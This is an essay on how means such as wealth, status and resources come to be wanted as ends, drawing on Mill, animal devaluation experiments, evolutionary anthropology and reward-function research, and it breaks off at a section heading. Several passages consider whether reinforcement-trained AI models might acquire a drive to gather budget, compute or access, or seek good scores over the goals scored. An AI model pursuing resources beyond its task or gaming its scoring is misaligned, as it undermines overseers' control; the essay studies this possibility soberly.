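# How means become ends: desires for status, wealth and resources under evolution and reinforcement learning

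## What does it mean to want a means for its own sake?

The stock example of a means that has become an end is the person who keeps saving money long after they have enough to buy everything they want. Philosophers wrote about such people long before psychologists tested anything similar in rats. The subject now matters to AI researchers too, because developers train AI systems by rewarding success, and on many tasks it helps to gather money, computing power or access first. A system trained that way might come to want those things even when they are of no use to it. Evolution is a possible precedent. Natural selection favoured ancestors who gained status and wealth, and their descendants may be what biologists call adaptation-executers, organisms that act on dispositions that once increased reproduction, without having reproduction as their goal.

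An instrumental desire is a desire for something only because one expects it to bring about something else. A terminal desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and it persists when the thing no longer serves any further end. Suppose a woman is saving for a house. If an aunt leaves her one and she stops saving, her desire to save was instrumental. If she is rich thirty years later and still saving, her desire is harder to classify. She may fear a long illness, want to leave the money to her children, or enjoy the standing it gives her among the neighbours, and any of these reasons would make the desire instrumental. It is terminal only if she would keep saving without any of them. She could also have both kinds of desire at once, which is probably the most common case.

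John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863) gives the classic account of how people come to want a means for its own sake. In itself, Mill wrote, money is no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People want it at first for what it buys. But money accompanies the satisfaction of so many different wants that the mind comes to associate it with satisfaction itself, and people eventually feel pleasure at having it and pain at lacking it. Mill observed that "the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it", and that the desire to possess money can keep growing while the wants it might serve fade.

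Mill treated power and fame in nearly the same way as money. He allowed that, unlike money, each brings some immediate pleasure that at least looks natural, but he attributed most of their attraction to the help they give with nearly everything else a person wants. On this account, a means that serves many ends attracts a stronger desire than a means that serves one. Much of the modern dispute is about whether something similar holds for an AI rewarded on many tasks.

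Mill also wanted to show that happiness is the only thing anyone desires as an end. A miser who wants money for itself looks like a counterexample, so Mill said that money had become part of the miser's happiness. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called Mill's admission about money a "naked and glaring contradiction" of the argument that people desire pleasure alone. Moore seems right that wanting money is different from wanting the pleasure of having it. Mill could equate them only by holding that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact. The difference matters for machines, because aiming at a resource can lead to quite different behaviour from aiming at the reward for getting it.

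### The devaluation test

Mill relied on self-observation, supplemented by observation of other people. This method doesn't work for animals, and it works poorly for a saver who has never asked herself why she saves. In a devaluation test, experimenters remove the payoff that a means used to bring and see whether the agent still pursues the means.

The first success came from Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. Then they removed the lever and made the rats ill after eating one of the foods, until the rats refused it. For the experimental group this was the pellet they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free one. Finally, they returned the lever, which no longer delivered any food.

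The lever delivered no pellets during the test because a rat that pressed and got a nauseating pellet could learn on the spot to stop, and the experimenters wanted to know what it had already learned in training. The control group was there to check whether sickness puts rats off pressing in general. Rats with an aversion to the earned pellet pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free one, and later retraining confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. So the rats had learned which pellet the lever produced. In *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe such behaviour as resting on a belief that pressing produces the pellet and a desire for the pellet. The illness removed the desire but not the belief, and the rats pressed less.

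Earlier attempts had all failed, probably because they used interval schedules, on which a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster earns little extra. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing a pellet. When Dickinson and colleagues matched the two schedules for reward per press in 1983, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained rats. Choice also matters. Perez and Dickinson report that rats that worked two levers for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation even on interval schedules, while rats with a single lever did not.

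After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a food they no longer want, but after extensive training they can keep pressing, according to the summary of animal research in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit because the rat's surroundings trigger it, even if the rat would reject the food when offered it.

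The amount of training needed to form a habit varies a great deal. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, puts it at about 360 rewarded presses when the lever is available throughout a long session. But when Bouton's laboratory let rats earn food only during a 30-second tone, they still responded to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. Predictability made the difference. Habits formed when every tone brought food but not when only half the tones did, although when the cue was the lever itself sliding into the box, habits formed even if only half the cues brought food. Bouton suspects that animals stop attending to what they do once the reward is predictable. Unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can bring a habitual action back under the control of its goal. The review *Expected Value of Control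 and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes many studies in which actions never became habitual, however long the training.

The evidence that longer training produces habits is weaker still for people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press keys for two snacks, fed them one of the snacks until they wanted no more, and tested them again. Volunteers with three days of practice kept pressing for the unwanted snack, while those with one day cut back. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits by longer training and failed every time. Two of the five experiments closely copied the snack study. In one of these, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses in training against 1,897 for the one-day group, yet both groups cut back on the unwanted snack about equally. Another of the five tested whether volunteers who had learned to press a pedal to avoid a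 shock to the wrist would keep pressing after the experimenters disconnected the electrode.

Two more teams repeated the snack study and also found no effect of longer training. Most of their volunteers had barely adjusted, however, and the teams proposed that a single day was enough to form the habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that many volunteers still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later. So the team paid in money, and devalued one of the two outcomes by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, longer training again made no difference to how far pressing fell. A cluster analysis put 71 of them in a group that adjusted strongly and 36 in a group that adjusted less, and the second group tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the first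 group did. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked on a person and how much that person adjusted was 0.32. This is modest and leaves room for other causes, but it counts against treating every unchanged response as a habit.

Other methods have given mixed results. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried a test in which pressing starts to prevent the reward, and it did no better. By contrast, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game, played in daily life, in which longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. Oddly, the most engaged players, who had the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. People surely have habits, but a few days of key-pressing in a laboratory does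 not seem to be a dependable way to create one.

Persistence after the payoff has gone is not enough to show a terminal desire, because habit can produce the same behavior. A rat may keep pressing a lever after the food has lost its appeal, but hardly anyone thinks it wants to press levers for its own sake. Mill drew this distinction when he wrote that "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself". The money experiment illustrates the opposite problem, in which the agent persists because the experimenter never really removed the payoff. Similarly, a rich saver who privately dreads poverty still has a reason to save beyond the money itself.

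One way to distinguish desire from habit is to test whether the agent will do something new to get the means. A saver who wants money will find another bank when hers closes, which she wouldn't do if she only had a habit of walking to the old branch. Research on curiosity offers a model for this test. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review experiments in which monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window, and in which animals learned other behaviour when the reward was a chance to explore. Exploration also stayed rewarding without further pairing with food, whereas a merely learned reward, such as a sound that used to announce food, stops being rewarding unless the food keeps coming. By that standard, a terminal desire for a means should still be able to teach the agent new behaviour after the means has stopped leading to other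 rewards, so a rat's persistence in pressing a lever is not enough to show one.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring what it does. The agent is the system that makes the choices. *Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, lays out the standard picture, in which the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is how likely it is to take each action in each situation. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each state or action, and the researcher usually writes it.

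Reward in this technical sense is not a resource because, as Juechems and Summerfield point out, an agent cannot store it or exchange it for anything. When an agent learns a video game, the points it receives as reward affect its learning and are then gone, while money in a bank account can still be spent tomorrow. An agent that collects coins inside a game is therefore not earning reward unless the reward function rewards collecting coins.

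Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much future reward follows from a state. In symbols, the value of a state s is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after, E stands for the average over what might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. Suppose a game pays one point for opening a chest, nothing for picking up the key, and γ is 0.9. An agent that holds the key and will open the chest on its next move is in a state worth 1. One move further back the state is worth 0.9, and two moves back 0.81. The key has scored nothing, yet states in which the agent holds it have acquired value, because of where they lead. Singh and colleagues treat the value function as the counterpart of learned reward in animals, and an agent that uses one steers towards the states it rates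 highly. The estimate can also go stale. If the chests disappear and learning has stopped, holding the key still looks like a good position to be in, and in one experiment agents trained with keys and chests did collect keys they had no use for.

A policy gradient is a training method that works on the policy directly, and makes actions more likely in proportion to how much better than expected they scored. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the agent and π(a|s) for the probability that it takes action a in state s, the basic update is

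change in θ ∝ (score − expected score) × ∇ log π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction in which to shift θ to make the action more likely. Say the agent expected 5 points from an attempt and got 8. Every action in the attempt then gets an upward push in proportion to the surplus of 3, even if it contributed nothing. The pushes on useless actions average out only over many attempts. The formula has no term for the agent's reason for acting, so an agent that picked up the key because it likes keys gets the same push as one that planned to use it on the chest.

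Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and so absorbs much of what people have written about money, ambition and planning. Developers usually then show it examples of good answers and tune it towards responses that people prefer. After that, they use reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing code that must pass a set of checks or running a long errand on a computer. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next piece of text is the action. The model can already imitate a miser or a careful accountant before it receives its first reward, so reinforcement can strengthen many behaviours that already exist.

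### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of tasks where getting a bigger budget early tended to raise the score. When the model is then given an unfamiliar task, it immediately requests a bigger budget.

A trained system that asks for budget in a new job may have an acquisitive drive, a terminal desire for resources, wealth or influence that operates across many kinds of situation. It may instead have a collection of task-specific rules. Each rule is a learned tendency to gather a resource, triggered only by cues from the tasks in which gathering it was rewarded, and the new job happens to contain some of those cues. The system may be planning towards another goal, so that its desire for the budget is instrumental and lasts only as long as the budget looks useful for that goal. Or it may be a reward-seeker, a trained system that aims to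 be scored well rather than to achieve the things being scored, and it asks for budget because it expects whoever does the scoring to approve. All four could earn the same score on the training tasks, and so could a mixture of them.

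## Do people pursue status and wealth as ends, or as routes to offspring?

People who work hard for a promotion rarely say they are doing it to have more descendants. Natural selection may have favoured ancestors who gained rank, but that is consistent with two different motives. People might have a general aim, perhaps unconscious, of leaving descendants, and pursue rank when it helps. Or they might have inherited a desire for rank itself, which they would keep even in a society where rank had no effect on how many children they raised.

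### Adaptation-executers and fitness-maximizers

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that organisms need not have the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible. Natural selection builds adaptations, which are features that solved problems ancestors kept meeting. Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of genes to later generations, through its own offspring and its relatives. Selection raises fitness only by changing which mechanisms organisms inherit. The individual then "blindly executes the programs it inherits" in whatever environment it meets. Some of those programs involve goals, such as staying warm. Tooby and Cosmides think people confuse the effects of selection with the goals of individuals because the feedback by which selection works looks so much like goal-seeking.

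Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the point with Israeli kibbutzim, where adults raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from infancy. The children grew up with little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to a mechanism that dampens sexual interest in anyone a person lived closely with in the first years of life. Among foragers those companions were often siblings, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. In the kibbutz it put people off suitable partners. A researcher who assumed that people pursue fitness would have to look for a hidden advantage in this. To show how easy it is to find one, Tooby and Cosmides invent the explanation that strangers might make better mates because they are easier to deceive.

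Sugar is the better-known example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in his short essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) that sugar and fat were scarce fifty thousand years ago, and a taste for them led people to the calories they needed. Calories are now plentiful and an excess of them does harm, but the taste has not changed. He argues that someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. He compares the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because the purpose of driving screws existed only in the designer's mind. He also notes that taste buds are sensors connected to the brain's reinforcement circuitry, and that they make people want more of what they have just eaten. So even here, part of the desire for chocolate may come from learning.

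Executing instructions doesn't rule out pursuing a goal. A chess program executes instructions and can still be trying to win, because it calculates how good each position is for winning and picks its moves accordingly. But nothing in the human brain seems to do the same for expected descendants, so the distinction between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness seems to hold. The two descriptions also lead to different predictions. People who maximized fitness as well as their information allowed would lose interest in sugar or wealth on finding out that it no longer helped them leave descendants, while the interest of people who execute adaptations should change little.

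### Wealth, rank and children in small societies

The Darwinian anthropologists of the 1970s and 1980s took the other side. William Irons predicted in 1979 that the cultural goals people really strive for should promote reproduction, so the people who do best by their own culture's standards should have the most children. *Those Who Can Do* (Turke and Betzig, 1985) tested this on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll with 446 inhabitants. The article opens with a local man of thirty telling the anthropologist, who had come to see how people spent their time, that most of them spent it "trying to make babies".

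Ifaluk had two groups of successful men, those with salaries and those of chiefly rank. Thirteen men held full-time salaried jobs, mostly as teachers, and a few more worked part-time. They earned $1 to $3 an hour, while selling copra, or dried coconut, brought a whole household $10 to $30 a month. The men of chiefly rank were the chiefs, their advisers and their likely successors. To estimate how many children a man in each group would father by the age of fifty, Turke and Betzig added up the average number of births to men in each five-year age band. The estimate was 7.99 for men who had ever drawn a salary, 5.63 for men of chiefly rank and 4.05 for men with neither advantage. The sitting chiefs had the lowest estimate, 3.30, but there were only seven of them, and Turke and Betzig suspected that venereal disease had left some of them sterile.

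Nearly all of the men had got their jobs before they began having children or soon afterwards, so larger families did not lead to their salaries. Salaries had come to Ifaluk only with the American administration after the Second World War, which means men were turning a new kind of wealth into larger families within a generation or two. This supports Irons. But Turke and Betzig went further and wrote that Darwinian theory predicts that people "strive to maximize genetic representation in future generations". Birth records cannot establish this, because men who liked good food, comfort and marriage, and never thought about their descendants, could have had just as many children.

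*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) draws on a much larger body of evidence, pooling 288 associations between men's status and their reproduction from 46 studies. Status could mean size or strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and the measures of reproduction included number of wives, births and surviving children. The average effect was 0.19, on a scale close to an ordinary correlation for small values, so status accounts for only some of the differences in men's reproduction, less than 4 per cent. The figure for male rank and mating success in other primates was 0.80.

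Von Rueden and Jaeggi mainly asked whether the link between status and reproduction is older than farming. Humans foraged for most of their history, and many foraging peoples are strongly egalitarian, so status might have mattered little to reproduction until there were rich men and kings. The effect did not differ significantly between ways of life. It was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who garden with simple tools, 0.18 among farmers with ploughs and 0.29 among herders, for whom there were only 15 results. Similarly, *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (2023) reports that reproductive inequality varied little with way of life across 90 populations, and suggests that norms favouring monogamy are part of the reason.

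The link therefore seems old enough for selection to have acted on it, at least in men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi left women out of their analysis and think women may seek status for different reasons. The link is also not dependable, even in poorer countries. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* (2020) reports that many studies have found no association between wealth and fertility or a negative one, especially in populations that take part in markets.

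Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objected to counting children as a way to identify adaptations. Calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, and the trait's effect on reproduction now is often a poor guide to that. If fever evolved to fight infection, for example, the individuals with the highest fevers might still have the fewest offspring, because they are the sickest. A trait can also correlate with high fertility only because something else causes both, or it can raise fertility today through an effect unrelated to why it evolved. Symons wrote that the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits people now.

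Symons's best case against the anthropologists is smoking among the Efe, who hunt and gather in the Ituri Forest of central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for a twelve-hour supply. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, which left them poorer, and poorer Efe men had more trouble getting wives. Symons's explanation was that selection had not had time to shape how the Efe respond to tobacco. Someone who expects behaviour to serve reproduction would instead have to find a hidden benefit in smoking.

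Adaptationists also face a problem, raised by Turke, that nobody can observe the ancestral conditions they appeal to. Tooby and Cosmides answered that the past caused present adaptations even if it is hard to observe, and that the design of living organisms is a record of it. Their logic is right, but in practice stories about ancestral advantage are easy to tell and hard to refute. More convincing evidence comes from environments so new that the two accounts predict different behaviour. Symons considered these natural experiments, and suggested that fast food may reveal more about human appetite than hunter-gatherer cooking does.

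### Wealth that no longer brings more descendants

Modern cities provide a natural experiment on the desire for wealth. *Social versus reproductive success* (Vining, 1986) reviewed evidence that people in urban societies with more wealth, success or measured ability have fewer children, and called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and sociobiologists had drawn most of their supporting evidence from that group. However, von Rueden and Jaeggi note that several later studies of modern countries find that richer men have slightly more children than poorer men, largely because poorer men more often have none. The old link between wealth and having more children has therefore weakened, and in some groups reversed, but it has not disappeared for men.

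One possible reply to Vining is that people do maximize fitness, but over several generations. A couple with two well-educated, prosperous children might eventually have more great-grandchildren than a couple with six poor ones. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* (2016) notes that many early studies of low fertility modelled whether it could increase fitness in the long run, but did not look at what people actually did. Testing the idea requires records that cover several generations of the same families.

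In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) used Swedish parish archives and national registers to follow 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, along with their descendants, to the end of 2009. They also knew how many children these people's parents had and the parents' position in society.

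Coming from a small family was a clear social advantage. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They also had higher incomes and were much more likely to go to university. The advantage was largest in families that already had a high position. A weaker advantage remained among the original parents' grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

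It did not lead to more descendants. Beyond the first generation, neither a small family nor a high position improved survival, marriage or fertility. For the people born in 1915–1929, Goodman and colleagues also calculated an estimate of long-term fitness:

F = Σ rᵢvᵢ

F is the sum of rᵢvᵢ over a person's living descendants, where rᵢ is how closely descendant i is related to that person (one half for a child, one quarter for a grandchild) and vᵢ is how many more children descendant i can expect to have, given their age, sex and existing children. Someone whose only living descendants are two grandchildren, each likely to have 1.6 more children, would score 2 × 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.8. In the study, where the average person had 1.7 children, F rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, up to the largest families. If having fewer children paid off in the long run, F should have been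 highest for people with a middling number.

These results amount to a naturally occurring devaluation test of wealth-seeking. In Sweden, a better position largely stopped bringing extra descendants, but families could still pursue it. The test differs from Adams and Dickinson's experiment in that their rats stopped wanting the payoff, whereas in Sweden the means stopped producing it. In both cases, though, an agent that wanted the means only for the payoff ought to stop pursuing the means. Swedish families instead kept having few children, who did well in school, and so gained position but left fewer descendants.

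Goodman and colleagues describe an explanation for such behaviour proposed by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. In his view, selection gave people a drive to seek wealth and status, as their culture defines them, and to balance family size against these goals. That worked while wealth and status closely predicted whether children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy nearly all children survive, and a family can always spend more on making each child competitive, so the same drive leads to small families.

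The Swedish data are observational, so parents who had few children may have differed from other parents in ways the registers do not record. A high position still raised the number of children in the next generation, especially for sons, who were less likely to remain childless. F also leaves out nieces and nephews, who contribute to fitness too. Out-of-date beliefs about how to maximize fitness could explain only some of the parents' behavior, because any couple can work out that three children are more descendants than two, and in a country where almost every child survives, there is little to offset that advantage.

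The Swedish registers are therefore good evidence that people are not chiefly after descendants, but much weaker evidence that they want wealth for its own sake. Parents who love their two children have a reason to seek a good position for them, and the registers can't be used to distinguish these parents from people who seek status for its own sake.

### Wanted for itself, or for what it brings?

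In a 2015 review of research from several fields, *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, the psychologists Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland concluded that the motive is fundamental. They defined status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person gets from others, as distinct from power or money. People's self-esteem and health seem to depend on their status, and they watch it closely and react strongly to threats to it. This holds across cultures, ages and personalities. The psychologists also argued that the desire for status is more than a form of the need to belong.

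Even if people don't pursue status in order to belong, they may pursue it for other things it brings. On Ifaluk, Turke and Betzig report, a chief gets extra fish when the men share out the catch, eats first at feasts and has more leisure. Elsewhere, according to von Rueden and Jaeggi, men of high status have more allies in a conflict and more help in illness or famine. A man who cared only about fish, rest and safety would therefore have good reason to want to be chief, to watch his standing closely and to be upset if he lost it. Much of the evidence in the 2015 review is as consistent with such a man as with one who values rank for its own sake.

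People may instead want power so that nobody can tell them what to do. An employee who wants to run her department may mainly want to be free of her manager. One could test this by giving her full control over her own work but no authority over anyone else. If she then loses interest in running the department, her desire for power was instrumental. The equivalent test for status would be to offer people admiration that can never lead to favours and see whether they still want it. This is hard to arrange outside a laboratory, because even an honour that carries no money tends to bring opportunities later.

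Psychologists have come closer to a clear test for wealth. In *Overearning* (2013), Christopher Hsee and colleagues let volunteers listen to pleasant music or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. In a second period, the volunteers could eat what they had earned but could not take leftovers home, so any chocolate they could not eat on the spot was useless to them. This ruled out the possibility, left open by the snack experiments, that volunteers were saving food for later. People who could earn at a high rate still earned far more than they ate.

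Hsee and colleagues attributed this behavior to what they called mindless accumulation, rather than to a desire like that of Mill's miser. People worked until they were tired, not until they had enough, and they put in about the same effort whether they earned at a high or low rate. Prompting them to think about what their earnings were for, or capping the earnings, could stop them from earning too much and leave them happier. Someone who wanted chocolates for their own sake would have no reason to stop when she remembered that she couldn't eat them all, and a cap should have annoyed her. So the experiment is better evidence of inertia than of a terminal desire. It also lasted only a few minutes, and extra earnings are usually useful in the volunteers' ordinary lives.

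Status is probably a stronger candidate than wealth for a terminal desire, since much of wealth's appeal may be the standing it gives. People most likely pursue status and wealth partly as ends and partly as means, in a mix that varies a lot from person to person. Some of the desire for them as ends may also be learned, as Mill thought.

### Has selection succeeded with humans anyway?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI alignment, thinks that arguments like these understate how well natural selection did. There are more than eight billion humans, which makes the species enormously successful at copying its genes, and most people want children. Cannell therefore argues that evolution is a poor precedent for training that produces the wrong goals.

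The population growth is real, but both accounts can explain it. Adaptation-executers will multiply just as fast as fitness-maximizers as long as the things they desire still lead to descendants, and for most of human history they did. Much of the recent growth came from falling child mortality, which does not depend on anyone wanting more descendants. The two accounts predict different outcomes only when the things people desire no longer lead to descendants, and there the evidence goes against Cannell. The people in the Uppsala study averaged 1.7 children in a country that could have fed many more. Goodman and colleagues noted in 2012 that more than half the world's people already lived in populations with fertility below the replacement level of 2.1.

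Cannell has a point about children. The desire for them is probably also a terminal desire, and it is much closer to fitness than the desire for rank, so it limits how far people stray from maximising fitness. But two children can be enough to satisfy it. A man who wanted as many copies of his genes as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would accept him, and very few men do. Over many generations, selection may favour people who want larger families, although Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data to test this. Those people would still be adaptation-executers, but with a stronger desire for children.

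## Why would natural selection build in a desire for the means?

If evolution rewards leaving descendants, the simplest design for an animal would seem to be a single desire for descendants and enough intelligence to work out how to have them. Some economists have asked why people aren't built this way, because their theories start from what people want and usually don't explain where those wants come from.

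### Too few children to learn from

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson considers an individual that must repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the individual wants it. Robson proved that if those numbers follow the rate at which each outcome tends to produce offspring, a simple rule of thumb is enough to find the best option. In a companion survey, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), he explains that the individual shouldn't just count its actual offspring because it will have too few to learn from.

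Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these odds. An animal that doesn't know which is better tries each once and commits to whichever gave more offspring, or picks at random after a tie. It gets two from A and one from B with probability 4/9, and a tie with probability 4/9, so it settles on A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and on B, the worse option, with probability 1/3.

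An animal born with a liking for A never makes this mistake. Leaving aside the trial itself, it averages 1.67 offspring, compared with 1.56 for the experimenter. After ten generations, the line born liking A would be about twice as numerous as an experimenting line that started at the same size. The inborn liking is better because it reflects the results of many ancestors' lives.

Robson and Robalino argue that selection would favour a desire over a fixed routine because local conditions change too fast for a routine. Food may have been good for ancestors over millions of years while the best place to find it changed every season. An animal that inherits a liking for food and learns where to look can use both kinds of information. Robson also points out that desires need fewer instructions. Choosing correctly between every pair of 100 foods would take 4,950 instructions, whereas giving each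 food a value takes only 100.

Robson compares desires to the piece values in the chess program Deep Blue. The program couldn't search to the end of most games, so it scored positions partly by which pieces were left. The comparison is helpful, but it makes human desires look more flexible than they are. A chess program will give up its queen if its search finds that doing so forces checkmate, because it ranks checkmate above any number of pieces. A person with a terminal desire for rank wouldn't give up rank so readily.

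### Desires that correct mistakes

How strongly should an animal want the means? Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, studied an animal that can accept or reject an option, such as some food that is risky to reach. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Its probability is p if the animal accepts and q if it rejects. The animal sees imperfect clues and forms an estimate, δ, of the difference p − q. It values success at 1 and failure at 0, and gets an extra utility y from eating itself. It therefore eats whenever y + δ is greater than zero. The y that leads to the most success satisfies

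E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

This means that when the animal is exactly undecided, eating and not eating should be equally good for it on average. If the animal already reads its clues correctly at that point, the best y is zero, and it should want only success.

Suppose instead that the true advantage of eating averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. An animal that thinks eating makes no difference would then be wrong, because eating raises its chance of success by 0.1. The true break-even point is δ = −0.2, so the best y is 0.2. If the clues were poorer and the true advantage averaged 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y would be 1, and the animal would eat almost regardless of what it believed. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't put off blinking for more than a few seconds, since they are unlikely ever to have good information that they shouldn't blink.

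On this theory, the strength of a desire depends on the mistake it corrects, and an act can be very valuable without needing a desire of its own. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of courtship, which people need not enjoy for itself if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. Likewise, evidence that rank helped ancestors reproduce is not enough to predict a terminal desire for rank, because ancestors who understood what rank would bring them and wanted those things would have sought rank anyway.

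Their explanation of why people fear snakes more than mushrooms shows that the mistakes that matter most are the ones experience doesn't correct in time. If poisonous snakes in a swamp killed one visitor in 1,000 and the other 999 noticed nothing, people who crossed it every day might learn nothing until a snake killed them. A poisonous mushroom that killed two eaters in 1,000 and made the rest sick would be deadlier, but nearly everyone who tried it would find out and stop. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore more useful than an inborn fear of mushrooms.

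Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary paper, worked out how much weight an inborn desire should get when the individual has information too. In their simplest case, the best action is a number the individual has to guess. Ancestral experience points to s and the individual's own observations point to t, both with some error. The best guess is x = λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ is the ancestral share of the total precision. If n is the number of offspring, an individual will make that guess if it maximizes the expected value of

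U = n − [λ/(1 − λ)] (x − s)²

The second term is a dislike of departing from what worked for ancestors. Its weight is 9 when λ is 0.9 and 0.11 when λ is 0.1, and it vanishes when the individual's own information is perfect. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are more dangerous overall. There is rarely a good reason to approach a bear, but whether to cross a river depends on the river. This is an anecdote, and the hikers could also have learned their fear of bears from stories.

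### Searching for the best reward function

Singh and colleagues turned the puzzle into a computer experiment with one search inside another. The inner search is learning, in which an agent spends its life working out how to get more of whatever its reward function rewards. The outer search stands in for natural selection. It tries many reward functions and picks the one whose agents end up fittest. In symbols, the best reward function is

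r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where the maximum is over all the reward functions r that the agent could have. Here h is the life history of an agent that learns with r in an environment drawn at random from those it might be born into, F(h) is the fitness it achieves, and E is the average over environments and lives.

The set of possible reward functions includes one that rewards fitness directly, so r*, the best function in the set, by definition does at least as well as that one. The experiments show whether some other reward function does better, and for which learners. Singh and colleagues accept that an agent would do just as well with a reward for fitness alone if it had unlimited time, an unchanging world and a learning method guaranteed to find the best behaviour.

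Their main experiment used a 6 × 6 grid, partly divided by walls, with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes' locations stayed the same during an agent's life but varied between environments. A closed box held food. When the agent opened one, it was half-open for a single step, and the agent had to eat during that step or the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness was the number of meals eaten in a lifetime.

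The team tried about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of each box. In one condition, boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and there was no food at all in the first half. The best reward functions were:

| State of the agent and boxes | Food throughout life | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
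| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both reward functions favour opening boxes as well as eating. This is obvious in the first column. In the second, the reward for a half-open box is negative, but it is 0.04 higher than the reward for any other hungry state, and only the differences affect which behaviour is best. The best functions that rewarded fitness alone gave every hungry state the same small penalty, whatever condition the boxes were in.

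Agents rewarded only for fitness mostly waited beside one box for it to close, which took ten steps on average. Agents with the best reward function moved back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both, which was usually quicker. The difference was clearest when food arrived late. An agent rewarded for opening boxes had spent the half of its life without food learning where the boxes were and how to reach them, so it could eat well as soon as food appeared, while the other agents had to start learning then.

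Opening a box never led to food during that first half, so the agents could not have learned to value it from eating. Their reward for opening boxes was there from birth and would have remained even if the food had never come, which makes it a reasonable model of a terminal desire.

More desire for the means was not always better. Agents with some reward functions kept both boxes open more often than agents with the best one, but ate less because they didn't stop to eat after opening a box. Part of the advantage of the best functions also came from how the agents learned. A small penalty for being hungry makes untried actions look better than familiar ones, which encourages exploration. Fitness rewards without that penalty did much worse. The search was therefore finding rewards that suited this particular learner as well as a world with boxes.

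Programmers sometimes add bonuses that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. These shaping rewards are equivalent to a head start in the agent's initial estimates, and their influence fades with experience. Singh and colleagues argue that such a bonus could have faded before the food arrived. A desire that has to sustain behaviour through a long period without benefit must not fade, so it will also outlast its usefulness.

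### Thirst, worms and simulated births

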